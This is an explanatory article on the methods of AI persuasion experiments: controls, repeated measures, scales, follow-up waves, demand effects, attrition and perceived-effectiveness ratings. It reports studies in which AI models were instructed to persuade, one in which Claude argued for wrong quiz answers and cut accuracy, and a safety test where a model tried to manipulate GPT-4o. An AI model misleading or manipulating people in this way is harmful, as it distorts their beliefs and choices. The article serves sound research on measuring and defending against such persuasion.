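# How AI persuasion studies measure attitude change, and how long the change lasts

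## How an AI persuasion experiment measures a change of mind

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. The system is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it usually persuades through written conversation. Researchers study AI persuasion with randomized experiments, in which they randomly assign some participants to talk with a persuasive AI and others to a control group that does not. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the persuasion group minus the average in the control group.

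Most of these experiments measure an attitude, meaning how favorably a person judges a policy, claim or organization. Participants report their own attitudes, typically by rating how much they agree with a statement. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders. They classed ten of the outcomes as attitudes, one as an intention and one as behavior (how often people in a quiz went along with the persuader).

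### From the first rating to the follow-up

Participants usually come from an online panel, a company's pool of people who answer surveys for money. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited participants through the panel Prolific, paying about £12 an hour. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant first rated a British policy stance on three items, each scored from 0 to 100. The average of the three scores was the starting attitude, a measurement called t0.

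Software then randomly assigned each participant to a conversation partner. Some talked with an AI instructed to persuade them, some with a human persuader, and some with an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The neutral chat is an active control, in which participants also spend time typing to an AI but read no arguments about the policy. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Immediately afterwards, at t1, participants answered the same three items again.

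Many studies stop there. Others add a follow-up wave, t2, in which researchers invite the same people back and ask the questions again. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. Other teams have waited two weeks, one month or two months.

### The effect as a difference between groups

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and t2 comes a month after the conversation.

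| | t0 | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Treated group | 50 | 61 | 55 |
| Treatment effect | – | 10 | 4 |

The treated group rose by 11 points between t0 and t1. The control group rose by 1 without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). A percentage point is one unit out of 100 on an agreement scale, or one person in a hundred for a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition.

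An experiment that measures each person twice still needs a control group, because answers change on their own. Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that about 25% of respondents give a different answer when asked the same question twice, even if nothing material has changed in between. These changes often cancel out in the average, but not always. If a researcher admits only people who score below 40, some of them scored low that day by chance, and their second answers will drift back up. Without a control group, that drift looks like persuasion. A news event between the two ratings, or a few minutes' thought about the topic, can also shift answers in a way that looks like persuasion. Both groups are exposed to these influences, so subtracting the control group's average change from the treatment group's removes the effects they share.

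In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian participants each held four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and after each one rated how far it had changed their views. No group had a neutral conversation, so the data cannot show how much of the reported change would have happened anyway, though they do allow comparisons between AI models or between kinds of people.

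Random assignment makes groups alike on average, yet in any one experiment they may start a little apart. Suppose the control group goes from 51 to 52 and the treated group from 49 to 60. Comparing only the final ratings gives 8 pp, while comparing the changes gives 10. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, defined their effect as the difference in final opinion. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression that also takes account of the first rating. In its simplest form the calculation is

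effect = (60 − 52) − b × (49 − 51) = 8 + 2b,

where b is the slope that links first ratings to final ratings in the data. With b = 0.8 the effect is 9.6 pp. In large samples the starting gap is usually small, and the choice matters little.

A larger problem is that an average does not show how many people moved, or how far. An effect of 10 pp can mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of the participants moved 50 points and the rest did not move. A person who starts at 30 and moves 10 points ends at 40 and still opposes the policy, while one who moves 50 points ends at 80 and now supports it.

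### Asking the same question before and after

Political scientists long avoided measuring the outcome before the treatment. They feared that the first question would draw attention to the issue, reveal the purpose of the study, or make people stick to their earlier answer to stay consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found that asking twice gave much the same results with more precision. Their article changed practice, and Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite a count of 83 peer-reviewed studies that relied on it in its first four years to justify measuring outcomes repeatedly.

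A larger test was less favorable to asking the outcome question twice. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran six earlier survey experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomized whether people answered the question once or twice. Asking twice reduced the measured effect by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), and by 21% in the three experiments that, like most AI persuasion studies, gave different treatments to different people.

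They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it makes the estimate more precise. In those three experiments, it reduced the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, by between 31% and 48%. Precision improves because a person's first answer predicts much of the second. If the two answers correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. At that correlation, a researcher who skipped the first question would need almost three times as many participants for the same precision.

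In AI persuasion studies, the t0 question is therefore more likely to make an effect look too small than too large. If the 20% reduction applied in full, a measured effect of 10 pp would have been 12.5 pp without the t0 question. This is only a rough guide, because Jordan and colleagues' treatments were a change of wording or a short text, and a long conversation may affect people's memory of their first answer differently.

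Their data also suggest that asking people how much they have changed, as Carrillo and colleagues did, is unreliable. Among participants whose two answers differed, half reported no change, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction. Subtracting one rating from the other at least doesn't require people to notice that their view has changed.

In a related design, each participant goes through both the treatment and the control condition, in random order. This design suits questions about wording better than questions about persuasion, because the treatment's effect may carry over into the second round. Liu and Zhang show that the combined estimate from the two rounds differs from the true effect by half of the gap in carryover between the two orders. If the true effect is 10 percentage points, people treated first keep 6 points when they reach the control condition, and people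 who start with the control condition carry nothing over, the combined estimate is 7 points. The error is larger when persuasion lasts longer.

### Scales and units

Of the twelve outcomes that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, nine used 5-point scales, two used scales of 0 to 100, and one was yes-or-no. Scales with 7 points are also common. Researchers convert a rating x on a scale from 1 to k to percentage points (pp) by computing 100 × (x − 1) / (k − 1). One step is worth 25 pp on a 5-point scale and about 17 pp on a 7-point scale. Coarse scales miss small changes because a participant who chose "agree" and now agrees slightly more has no option between "agree" and "strongly agree".

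A raw effect is measured in the units of the original scale. A standardized effect is the raw effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' answers spread. An effect of 10 percentage points is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.25 if it is 40. Meta-analyses often use Hedges' g, a standardized difference corrected for small samples. Standardizing allows comparison across scales, but it can change how large a result seems. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment on people's readiness to admit that they may be wrong, a shift of 0.187 scale points corresponds to g = 0.41, which is conventionally close to a medium effect.

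Researchers often measure attitudes and actions in different units within the same study. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in its second experiment, AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. The first figure is a change in the share of people who signed, and the second is a change on a rating scale, so the bigger number does not necessarily mean a bigger effect.

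### What remains at follow-up

The retained share expresses durability as a single number:

retained share = treatment effect at t2 / treatment effect at t1.

In the invented example, the share of the effect that persists is 4 / 10, or 40%. The control group also has to answer again at t2, because everyone's opinions may have shifted in the meantime. The ratio also depends on whose answers are included. If the people who return at t2 had an immediate effect of only 8 pp, the share among them is 50%, and dividing by the full sample's 10 pp would understate it. Researchers have disagreed about how to compute persistence.

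A retained share does not measure the size of the original effect, and it is often less certain than it looks. In the intellectual humility experiment, the retained share was 1.02 after 14 days, so the point estimate showed no decay, but the confidence interval for the difference between the immediate and later effects extended about 0.09 scale points either way, roughly half of the effect itself. The data are therefore consistent with both full persistence and a loss of nearly half the effect within two weeks.

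### Demand effects, ceiling effects and attrition

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers or behavior because they guess what the researchers expect and go along with it. Someone who has spent 15 minutes with a chatbot arguing for a sugar tax can easily guess the hypothesis and may raise their support from 50 to 60 out of politeness. An active control does not remove this effect, because participants who chat about a neutral topic have no hint of which way to move. Any polite shift in the treated group is therefore counted as part of the treatment effect. Separate experiments are needed to measure how often people behave this way.

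A ceiling effect occurs when a study underestimates persuasion because many participants start at the top of the scale and can't move higher. If 40% of a sample start at 100 and a conversation moves everyone else up by 10 points, the average effect is 6 points. In the expert-persuader experiments, AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 pp among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 pp among people with fairly high initial agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may arise because people who already agreed had less room to move up.

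Attrition is the loss of participants between assignment to a group and a later measurement. It distorts results most when the groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose that 80 of 100 treated participants move by 12.5 points and the other 20 do not move, so the true average is 10. If those 20 find the chatbot irritating and close the window before t1, the measured average is 12.5.

Few participants usually drop out during a single session. In the four expert-persuader experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% did, though in two of them the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated AI's advantage under extreme assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero. More people drop out over longer periods. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 answered again months later. Carrillo and colleagues began with 2,644 registered users,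 of whom 814 completed all four weekly conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. People who finish such a program are probably more interested in talking with an AI than those who quit.

### From attitude to intention to behavior

Persuasion outcomes can be ranked by how close they are to action. An attitude ("I support this petition") is the furthest from action, followed by an intention ("I would sign it"), which is what a participant says they will do. A behavioral outcome is an act that the researchers observe. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a real petition page and completed every step. Donations can also be real or hypothetical. Participants in the expert-persuader experiments could give away part of a £1 bonus, while those in Carrillo and colleagues' study divided a hypothetical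 €100 between themselves and a charity. The hypothetical gift is closer to an intention than to an act because it cost participants nothing.

A change in someone's rating does not guarantee that they will act. Acting takes time, money or the disclosure of a name, none of which a rating requires. Signing a petition is also all or nothing. A person who moves from 20 to 40 on the agreement scale raises the average attitude considerably but will probably still not sign, while a person who was at 95 all along does not raise the average but may sign simply because someone asked. In the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, and the effects on behavior among people who already did. An experiment that measures only agreement can therefore overestimate what a conversation will make people do, and it can also miss action by people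 who already agreed.

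## Early studies that asked for agreement once, right after the argument

By early 2024, experiments with GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had suggested that AI could write political messages about as persuasive as those written by people. Three studies published in 2024 and 2025 set the pattern for much of the later work. In all three, participants rated their agreement before the argument and again within minutes of it, with no later follow-up.

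### Anthropic's written arguments

In April 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They compiled 56 claims on 28 topics that people seldom argue about, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration and the regulation of emotional AI companions. They expected opinions on such topics to be easier to change, so the shifts they measured may be larger than similar texts would produce on a long-contested issue.

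For each claim, three participants wrote an argument of about 250 words and competed for a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims under four different prompts. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument and rated the claim again. An argument's score was the average change among its three readers. The study involved 3,832 people.

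Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, did not differ significantly from the human writers. Three readers are too few to judge a single argument, but the averages rest on many more: 56 claims, four prompts and three readers make 672 ratings per model, and the human arguments received 504. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the gap between a model and the humans is

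√(1/672 + 1/504) ≈ 0.06 points.

A true gap of 0.1 points, or just under 2 pp, could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Most readers either gave the same rating twice or moved up by one point. Anthropic suspected anchoring, or staying close to one's first answer. That would fit the later finding by Jordan and colleagues that asking twice shrinks measured effects.

### The control with indisputable facts

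In Anthropic's study, the researchers checked for drift in people's ratings by having Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average change was close to zero. No group rated the policy claims twice without reading an argument in between.

The control result is useful evidence about how carelessly readers answered. Nearly everyone should start at 7 on such a claim, so a careless second answer could only lower the rating, as would being persuaded by the argument. If many readers had clicked at random the second time, the control would have shown a large "persuasive" effect.

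The control is much weaker evidence about whether participants reported agreement out of politeness, because pleasing the researchers would have meant denying something they knew to be true. On the ethics of space exploration, participants could move from 4 to 5 without contradicting anything they knew. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable or to follow the instructions, and only later experiments tested for such demand effects directly. People's answers to the control questions also hardly vary, whereas their answers to unfamiliar policy questions vary a good deal from one asking to the next.

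The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the shifts. If readers add half a point out of politeness whatever they read, every score is half a point too high, but the order stays the same. The order would change only if readers were more polite about some texts than others.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied conversations instead of single texts in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They paired 900 people in the United States with either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, for a ten-minute written debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and could tailor arguments to these details.

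Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue. Software then assigned the sides at random. The researchers recoded the ratings so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent's side. They kept the rating A for participants who argued against the proposition and replaced it with 6 − A for those who argued in favor. For example, if someone argued for school uniforms and their rating dropped from 4 to 3, their recoded score rose from 2 to 3.

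The main result was that GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%), compared with debates between two people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debate a human end up above a given point on the agreement scale, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a share of 44%, or 14 more people in every hundred.

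Salvi and colleagues also reported that personalized GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. This figure is the odds ratio of 1.812 converted to a probability, 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, and it excludes ties. Many comparisons can end in a tie because there are only five possible answers. If 40% did, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 39% of all comparisons and less persuasive in 21%.

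In a simpler regression, personalized GPT-4 moved people 0.36 scale points further toward the opponent's side than human debaters did (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). The scale spans four steps, so this is 9 pp (3 to 15 pp). An average of 0.36 could mean that about one person in three answered one step higher.

Those 9 points are an advantage over human debaters, and the study had no comparison group that talked about a neutral topic. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent and toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because spending ten minutes writing arguments for a position made it more convincing to them. If, for instance, people who debated a human moved 0.2 points away from their opponent and people who debated GPT-4 moved 0.16 points toward it, the difference would be 0.36, even though the AI had changed opinions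 very little.

The ratings may also partly reflect how willing people were to concede. Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, and those who believed they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing with their opponent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accept losing to an AI than to a human. They also note that the causation could run the other way, with people guessing "AI" because the arguments were good. Adjusting for the guess left most of the advantage in place (70.2%). The adjustment can't fully settle which explanation is right, because participants guessed only after the debate, when the arguments could already have influenced their guesses.

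In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected one of their conclusions in *Author Correction*. They had reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but this finding rested on a calculation error. The estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The advantage of personalized GPT-4 over human debaters stands, but the experiment does not establish that the personal information caused it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports personalization effects of less than one percentage point. An experiment with intervals 12 points wide could not have detected an effect that small.

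### Three outcomes in one experiment

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) asked participants about more than agreement. They ran two preregistered experiments in the United States in May 2024, one about immigration (1,862 participants) and one about politics in school classrooms (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position, either in a single message or in a six-turn conversation. The control groups read a message about board games or chatted with the AI about them.

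Participants answered three policy questions on 7-point scales before and after, and the researchers averaged the answers. Averaging makes the measure finer, because one step on one of the three items moves the average by less than 6 pp, while one step on the single question that Salvi and colleagues used moves the score by 25 pp. Compared with the control groups, most of the AI treatments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 pp. The exception was a conversation about immigration modeled on motivational interviewing, a counseling technique. In that conversation, the AI offered no arguments of its own and tried to draw them out of the participant.

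After the AI treatment, participants also said how likely they would be to vote for a hypothetical candidate who held the position the AI had defended. The effects on voting intention were about as large as those on attitudes, but Argyle and colleagues call stated voting intention an imperfect proxy for behavior.

The third outcome was democratic reciprocity, which means seeing people with opposing views as reasonable and worthy of respect. The effects were smaller and less consistent, and reciprocity rose significantly only in the conversations about schools. Argyle and colleagues suggest that it may have risen there because the AI used tolerance of diversity as an argument in many of those conversations. If so, the rise was partly a direct effect of the AI's arguments, and does not show that people respect their opponents more once they agree with them more.

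A researcher who measured only attitudes could have concluded that AI conversations bring political opponents closer together, while one who measured only reciprocity would have concluded that they mostly don't. The same team had found the reverse in 2023, when AI assistance in political conversations raised reciprocity without changing anyone's position on the issue.

Differences in precision could explain some of the contrast. The researchers asked about reciprocity only at the end, so they could not use an earlier answer to reduce noise. But they also asked about the candidate only at the end, and still found clear effects.

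### Rating the message instead of the change

Many researchers have used a shortcut. They show people a message and ask how persuasive it seems, a measure communication researchers call perceived message effectiveness. It requires no rating before the message, and one participant can judge many messages. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (2025), participants rated messages about the HPV vaccine. ChatGPT's messages scored higher than human ones on themes such as stigma and conformity, and lower on the convenience of getting vaccinated. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written donation appeals received an average persuasiveness rating of 5.09, against 4.84 for appeals written by people.

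Such ratings also appear in studies that seem to measure attitudes. Two of the ten outcomes that Hölbling and colleagues classed as attitudes were ratings of how effective GPT-3's vaccination messages seemed. They accepted these ratings only because the study had no measure closer to a change of belief, and they warn that ratings of this kind may overstate persuasion.

AI companies have relied on similar judgments in safety testing. OpenAI estimated a roughly 80% to 90% probability that a reply from its o1 model would rank as more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. The human replies came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* based a "medium" rating for persuasion risk on this test and three others. In two of those, the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o, another AI, in a simulated game.

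The evidence for using these ratings is correlational. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. They concluded that such ratings help in choosing between messages.

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe tested that conclusion in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings on perceived and actual persuasiveness was −0.05, practically zero. Other researchers defended the ratings in published replies.

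The two sets of findings are compatible, because the first compares people and the second compares messages. In this invented example, three people read message A and three others read message B:

| | Persuasiveness rating (1 to 7) | Movement toward the message (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 2, 6, 10 (average 6) |
| Message B | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) | 4, 8, 12 (average 8) |

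Across the six people, ratings and movement correlate at 0.83. Yet message A has the higher average rating, and message B moved people more.

The correlation between people probably arises because those who already lean toward a view find arguments for it convincing. A smoker who has set a date for quitting will probably rate an anti-smoking advertisement higher than a committed smoker does, and is also more likely to quit, even if the advertisement has no effect on either of them. So a higher average rating for an AI's messages is weak evidence that those messages change more minds.

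Ratings and attitudes can also respond differently within one experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could receive their heart rate and pupil size. Persuasiveness ratings were lower in the second half, but participants moved toward the chatbot's position about as much as before. The sample is very small, and because the announcement always came at the midpoint, the ratings may have dropped for another reason, such as tiredness.

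In its 2024 study, Anthropic tried having AI models rate the messages, which would be cheaper still, but the models' scores did not correlate well with how much human readers changed their views.

Measured attitude change has a better record for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effect sizes from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether studies measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. This supports using attitude change to decide which of two messages works better, but not to predict how many people will act.

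### What later experiments changed

Argyle and colleagues had already averaged several items and used a neutral conversation as an active control. Both practices became more common, as did scales from 0 to 100. Averaging reduces random error. If three answers have independent and equally large errors, their average has 42% less error than a single answer.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger models persuade more, a question Anthropic had studied earlier. They included a control group, so the effects they measured do not depend on how well a human opponent argued.

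Researchers also began to add follow-up waves, which require careful timing of the debriefing as well as a second questionnaire. Salvi and colleagues told participants at the end of the session whether their opponent had been an AI, and Argyle and colleagues also debriefed theirs immediately. If either team had asked again a month later, the answers would have reflected both the argument and what participants had since learned about its source.

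## Whether participants answer to please the researcher

Participants can guess which answer the researchers hope for without producing a demand effect. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2022) distinguish between awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and the strategy used to comply. A participant might not notice what the researchers expect, or might notice and not care. One who wants to help still has to turn that wish into an answer, for example by moving a slider from 50 to 60. Corneille and Lush also stress that expectations can produce genuine experiences. Someone who expects the AI to be convincing may feel convinced for a while and report that feeling honestly.

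### Evidence from surveys and laboratory tasks

The concern goes back to the psychiatrist Martin Orne, who noticed how much volunteers will do for an experimenter. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes an experimenter asking two groups to do five push-ups. People who had agreed to do a favor typically replied "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" In another trial, volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of additions to work through, and after five and a half hours the experimenter gave up before they did. The groups had only three or four members, so these examples illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

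Orne concluded that volunteers want the study to succeed and try to be "good subjects". He used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal a study's hypothesis. One of his examples was a test that people take twice with a treatment in between, which is now the standard design in AI persuasion research. But he suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. An obvious hypothesis could therefore make an effect look too large or too small.

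Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested the concern by revealing the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents in total. In one experiment, respondents chose between news items from different outlets. Before choosing, some read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, some read the opposite prediction, and some read neither. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

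(effect among people who read the hypothesis) − (effect among people who did not).

If participants try to help, this difference should be positive. It was not reliably above zero in any of the experiments.

The researchers also offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against another country and by about 5 points in one about welfare. Respondents there could evidently change their answers to support the hypothesis, but did not do so without pay. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference.

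These results are less conclusive than they look, because many respondents did not take in the hypothesis. When Mummolo and Peterson later asked people to pick it from a list, 33% of those who had received no information chose correctly. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 points. If the effect grew by 10 points among the people who learned the hypothesis this way, the average effect would grow by only 1.4 to 1.9 points, which is easy to miss.

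Another of their tests looked at respondents who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment, since they were the most likely to guess the next one. Among people who had received no hints, the treatment effect was 6 points larger for these respondents, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. If it were real and came entirely from a wish to please the researcher, it would inflate an average effect of about 18 points by two or three points. A bias of that size would matter little for an AI that moves ratings by 10 points or more, but it could account for most of the 2.5 to 4 points that Argyle and colleagues measured.

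Economists have a way to estimate how large this bias could be. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) used eleven standard tasks and led some participants to believe that the researchers wanted a high answer and others that they wanted a low one. If this push is at least as strong as any pressure already in the experiment, the answer people would give without pressure lies between the two group averages. These bounds were on average 0.13 standard deviations apart, or about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 2017 working paper version describes seven preregistered experiments with around 19,000 participants.

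The uncertainty is larger for a treatment effect, because both groups may be answering to please the researchers. Suppose the control group averages between 49 and 52 depending on what its members think the researchers want, and the treated group between 58 and 61. The true effect could then be as small as 58 − 52 = 6 points or as large as 61 − 49 = 12. The method fails if the experiment itself already puts more pressure on participants than the researchers' added hint does, which is a real possibility when the treatment is 15 minutes of arguments and the hint is one sentence in the instructions.

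*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. However, *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior* (Ji, 2026) reports an effect on stated intentions in an experiment on prediabetes messages with 531 participants. Some participants learned the study's true persuasive purpose, some learned a false purpose, and some learned nothing about it. Disclosing the true purpose made people state a stronger intention to look for information about prediabetes, but it did not make them look for more. Awareness of the hypothesis statistically accounted for the whole increase in stated intention, but this explanation is less certain than the increase itself because Ji measured awareness after the experiment and did not assign it at random.

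AI persuasion experiments are probably more like Ji's study than like Mummolo and Peterson's surveys. Many of the hypotheses in those surveys concerned a difference between two versions of a text, but each respondent saw only one version. To help the researchers, a respondent had to work out how people who saw the other version would answer. Ji's participants could help just by expressing a stronger intention, and a person who has just heard an AI argue for a policy can help just by agreeing more with the policy.

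### From a short text to a long conversation

Participants' inattention may protect ordinary surveys from demand effects. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays this objection to the findings of Mummolo and Peterson, who also mention inattention as one possible mechanism. People who talk with an AI are probably more attentive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 British experiments, participants had to complete only two turns of conversation but averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

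Mummolo and Peterson also argue that online surveys are safer than laboratory studies because no experimenter is in the room to give hints. A chatbot could bring back some of the pressure to please, since it keeps pressing the participant to agree. Nobody has measured how much politeness toward a chatbot affects the ratings people give afterwards.

Researchers can hide a study's purpose only in some designs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had participants discuss everyday questions with an AI that could have a hidden incentive, and added distractor questions at the start to reduce priming and compliance. When an AI openly argues for a policy, distractor questions can disguise the purpose of the first rating but not the second.

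No published AI persuasion experiment appears to have randomized what participants believe the researchers hope to find. A study could easily add this test by telling some participants, between the conversation and the second rating, that the researchers expect most people to move toward the AI's position, and telling others that the researchers expect most people to keep their original view. The difference between the two groups would estimate how strongly people respond to the researchers' wishes.

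Several experiments come close to testing this by telling participants the AI's aim. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which replicates and extends an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using a more general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48%.

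In the second of these experiments, another group received the general warning and was also told which answer the AI would argue for. If people were just giving the answer they knew the AI was arguing for, this group should have moved further than the group that received only the general warning. The two warnings reduced attitude change by similar amounts, 3.5 and 3.2 points. But the difference between them is uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, and everyone would have learned the AI's position from the conversation anyway.

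*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 1,500 participants. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with a label that only identified it as an AI. It also lowered ratings of the chatbot's warmth by 5 points, so some of the agreement that disclosure removed could have been politeness.

These results count against the idea that people who recognize a persuasion attempt generally go along with it. They do not measure how much participants answer to please the researcher, because a warning can make people more skeptical of the AI and may also suggest that the researchers hope to see resistance. A participant eager to please might then report less attitude change.

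### A quiz with prizes for accuracy

Another way to deal with demand is to give participants something to lose by answering to please the researcher. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a quiz that had prizes for accuracy, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger first.) They recruited 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were true-or-false trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer two weeks later.

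Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. Another 354 chatted about each question with a human partner, and the remaining 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input might or might not be helpful.

| | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
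|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |

People who worked alone could move on after 20 seconds, whereas the others had to spend at least two minutes on each question. The extra time may have contributed to the gains, but it probably doesn't explain the losses. Comparing the same people under both kinds of advice is cleaner. Quiz takers paired with Claude were right 27 percentage points more often when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one.

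Everyone received £5 for taking part, and the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a partner received another £10. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an answer but chooses the other one to be agreeable. Their chance of being right on that question falls from 90% to 10%. In general, a person who is confident in an answer with probability p gives up

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

correct answers by choosing the other. With p = 0.9 the cost is 0.8 of a correct answer, but with p = 0.5 it is zero. The prize therefore discourages politeness among people who think they know the answer, and does nothing to discourage it among people who are guessing.

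The sums were also small. The average chance of winning was 7%, so the prize was worth about 70 pence on average for the whole quiz, and people who thought they were doing badly had little to lose. The money alone therefore does not rule out demand effects.

A quiz offers more protection against answers meant to please the researcher, because the obvious way to be a good participant is to answer correctly. Participants who wanted to do well or earn a bonus had reason to choose the right answer, yet Claude still led many of them away from it, including on easy questions. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the twelve questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, and the loss from Claude's misleading advice shrank from 15.1 to 10.9 points. The loss was therefore larger on the easy questions, where most people would have known the answer and giving it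 up could cost them bonus money.

Quiz takers also responded to the quality of the advice. With each question, they became about 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude's misleading advice, but not significantly less likely to follow its correct advice. After questions where quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer even though Claude had argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People who only wanted to be agreeable would have had no reason to become warier. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people were trying to judge whether they could rely on their partner.

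A second experiment with 559 participants replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, and used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. Misleading advice reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. Some of these questions, such as whether the moon landings were staged, were closer to people's convictions than the forecasts were, but they still had a correct answer.

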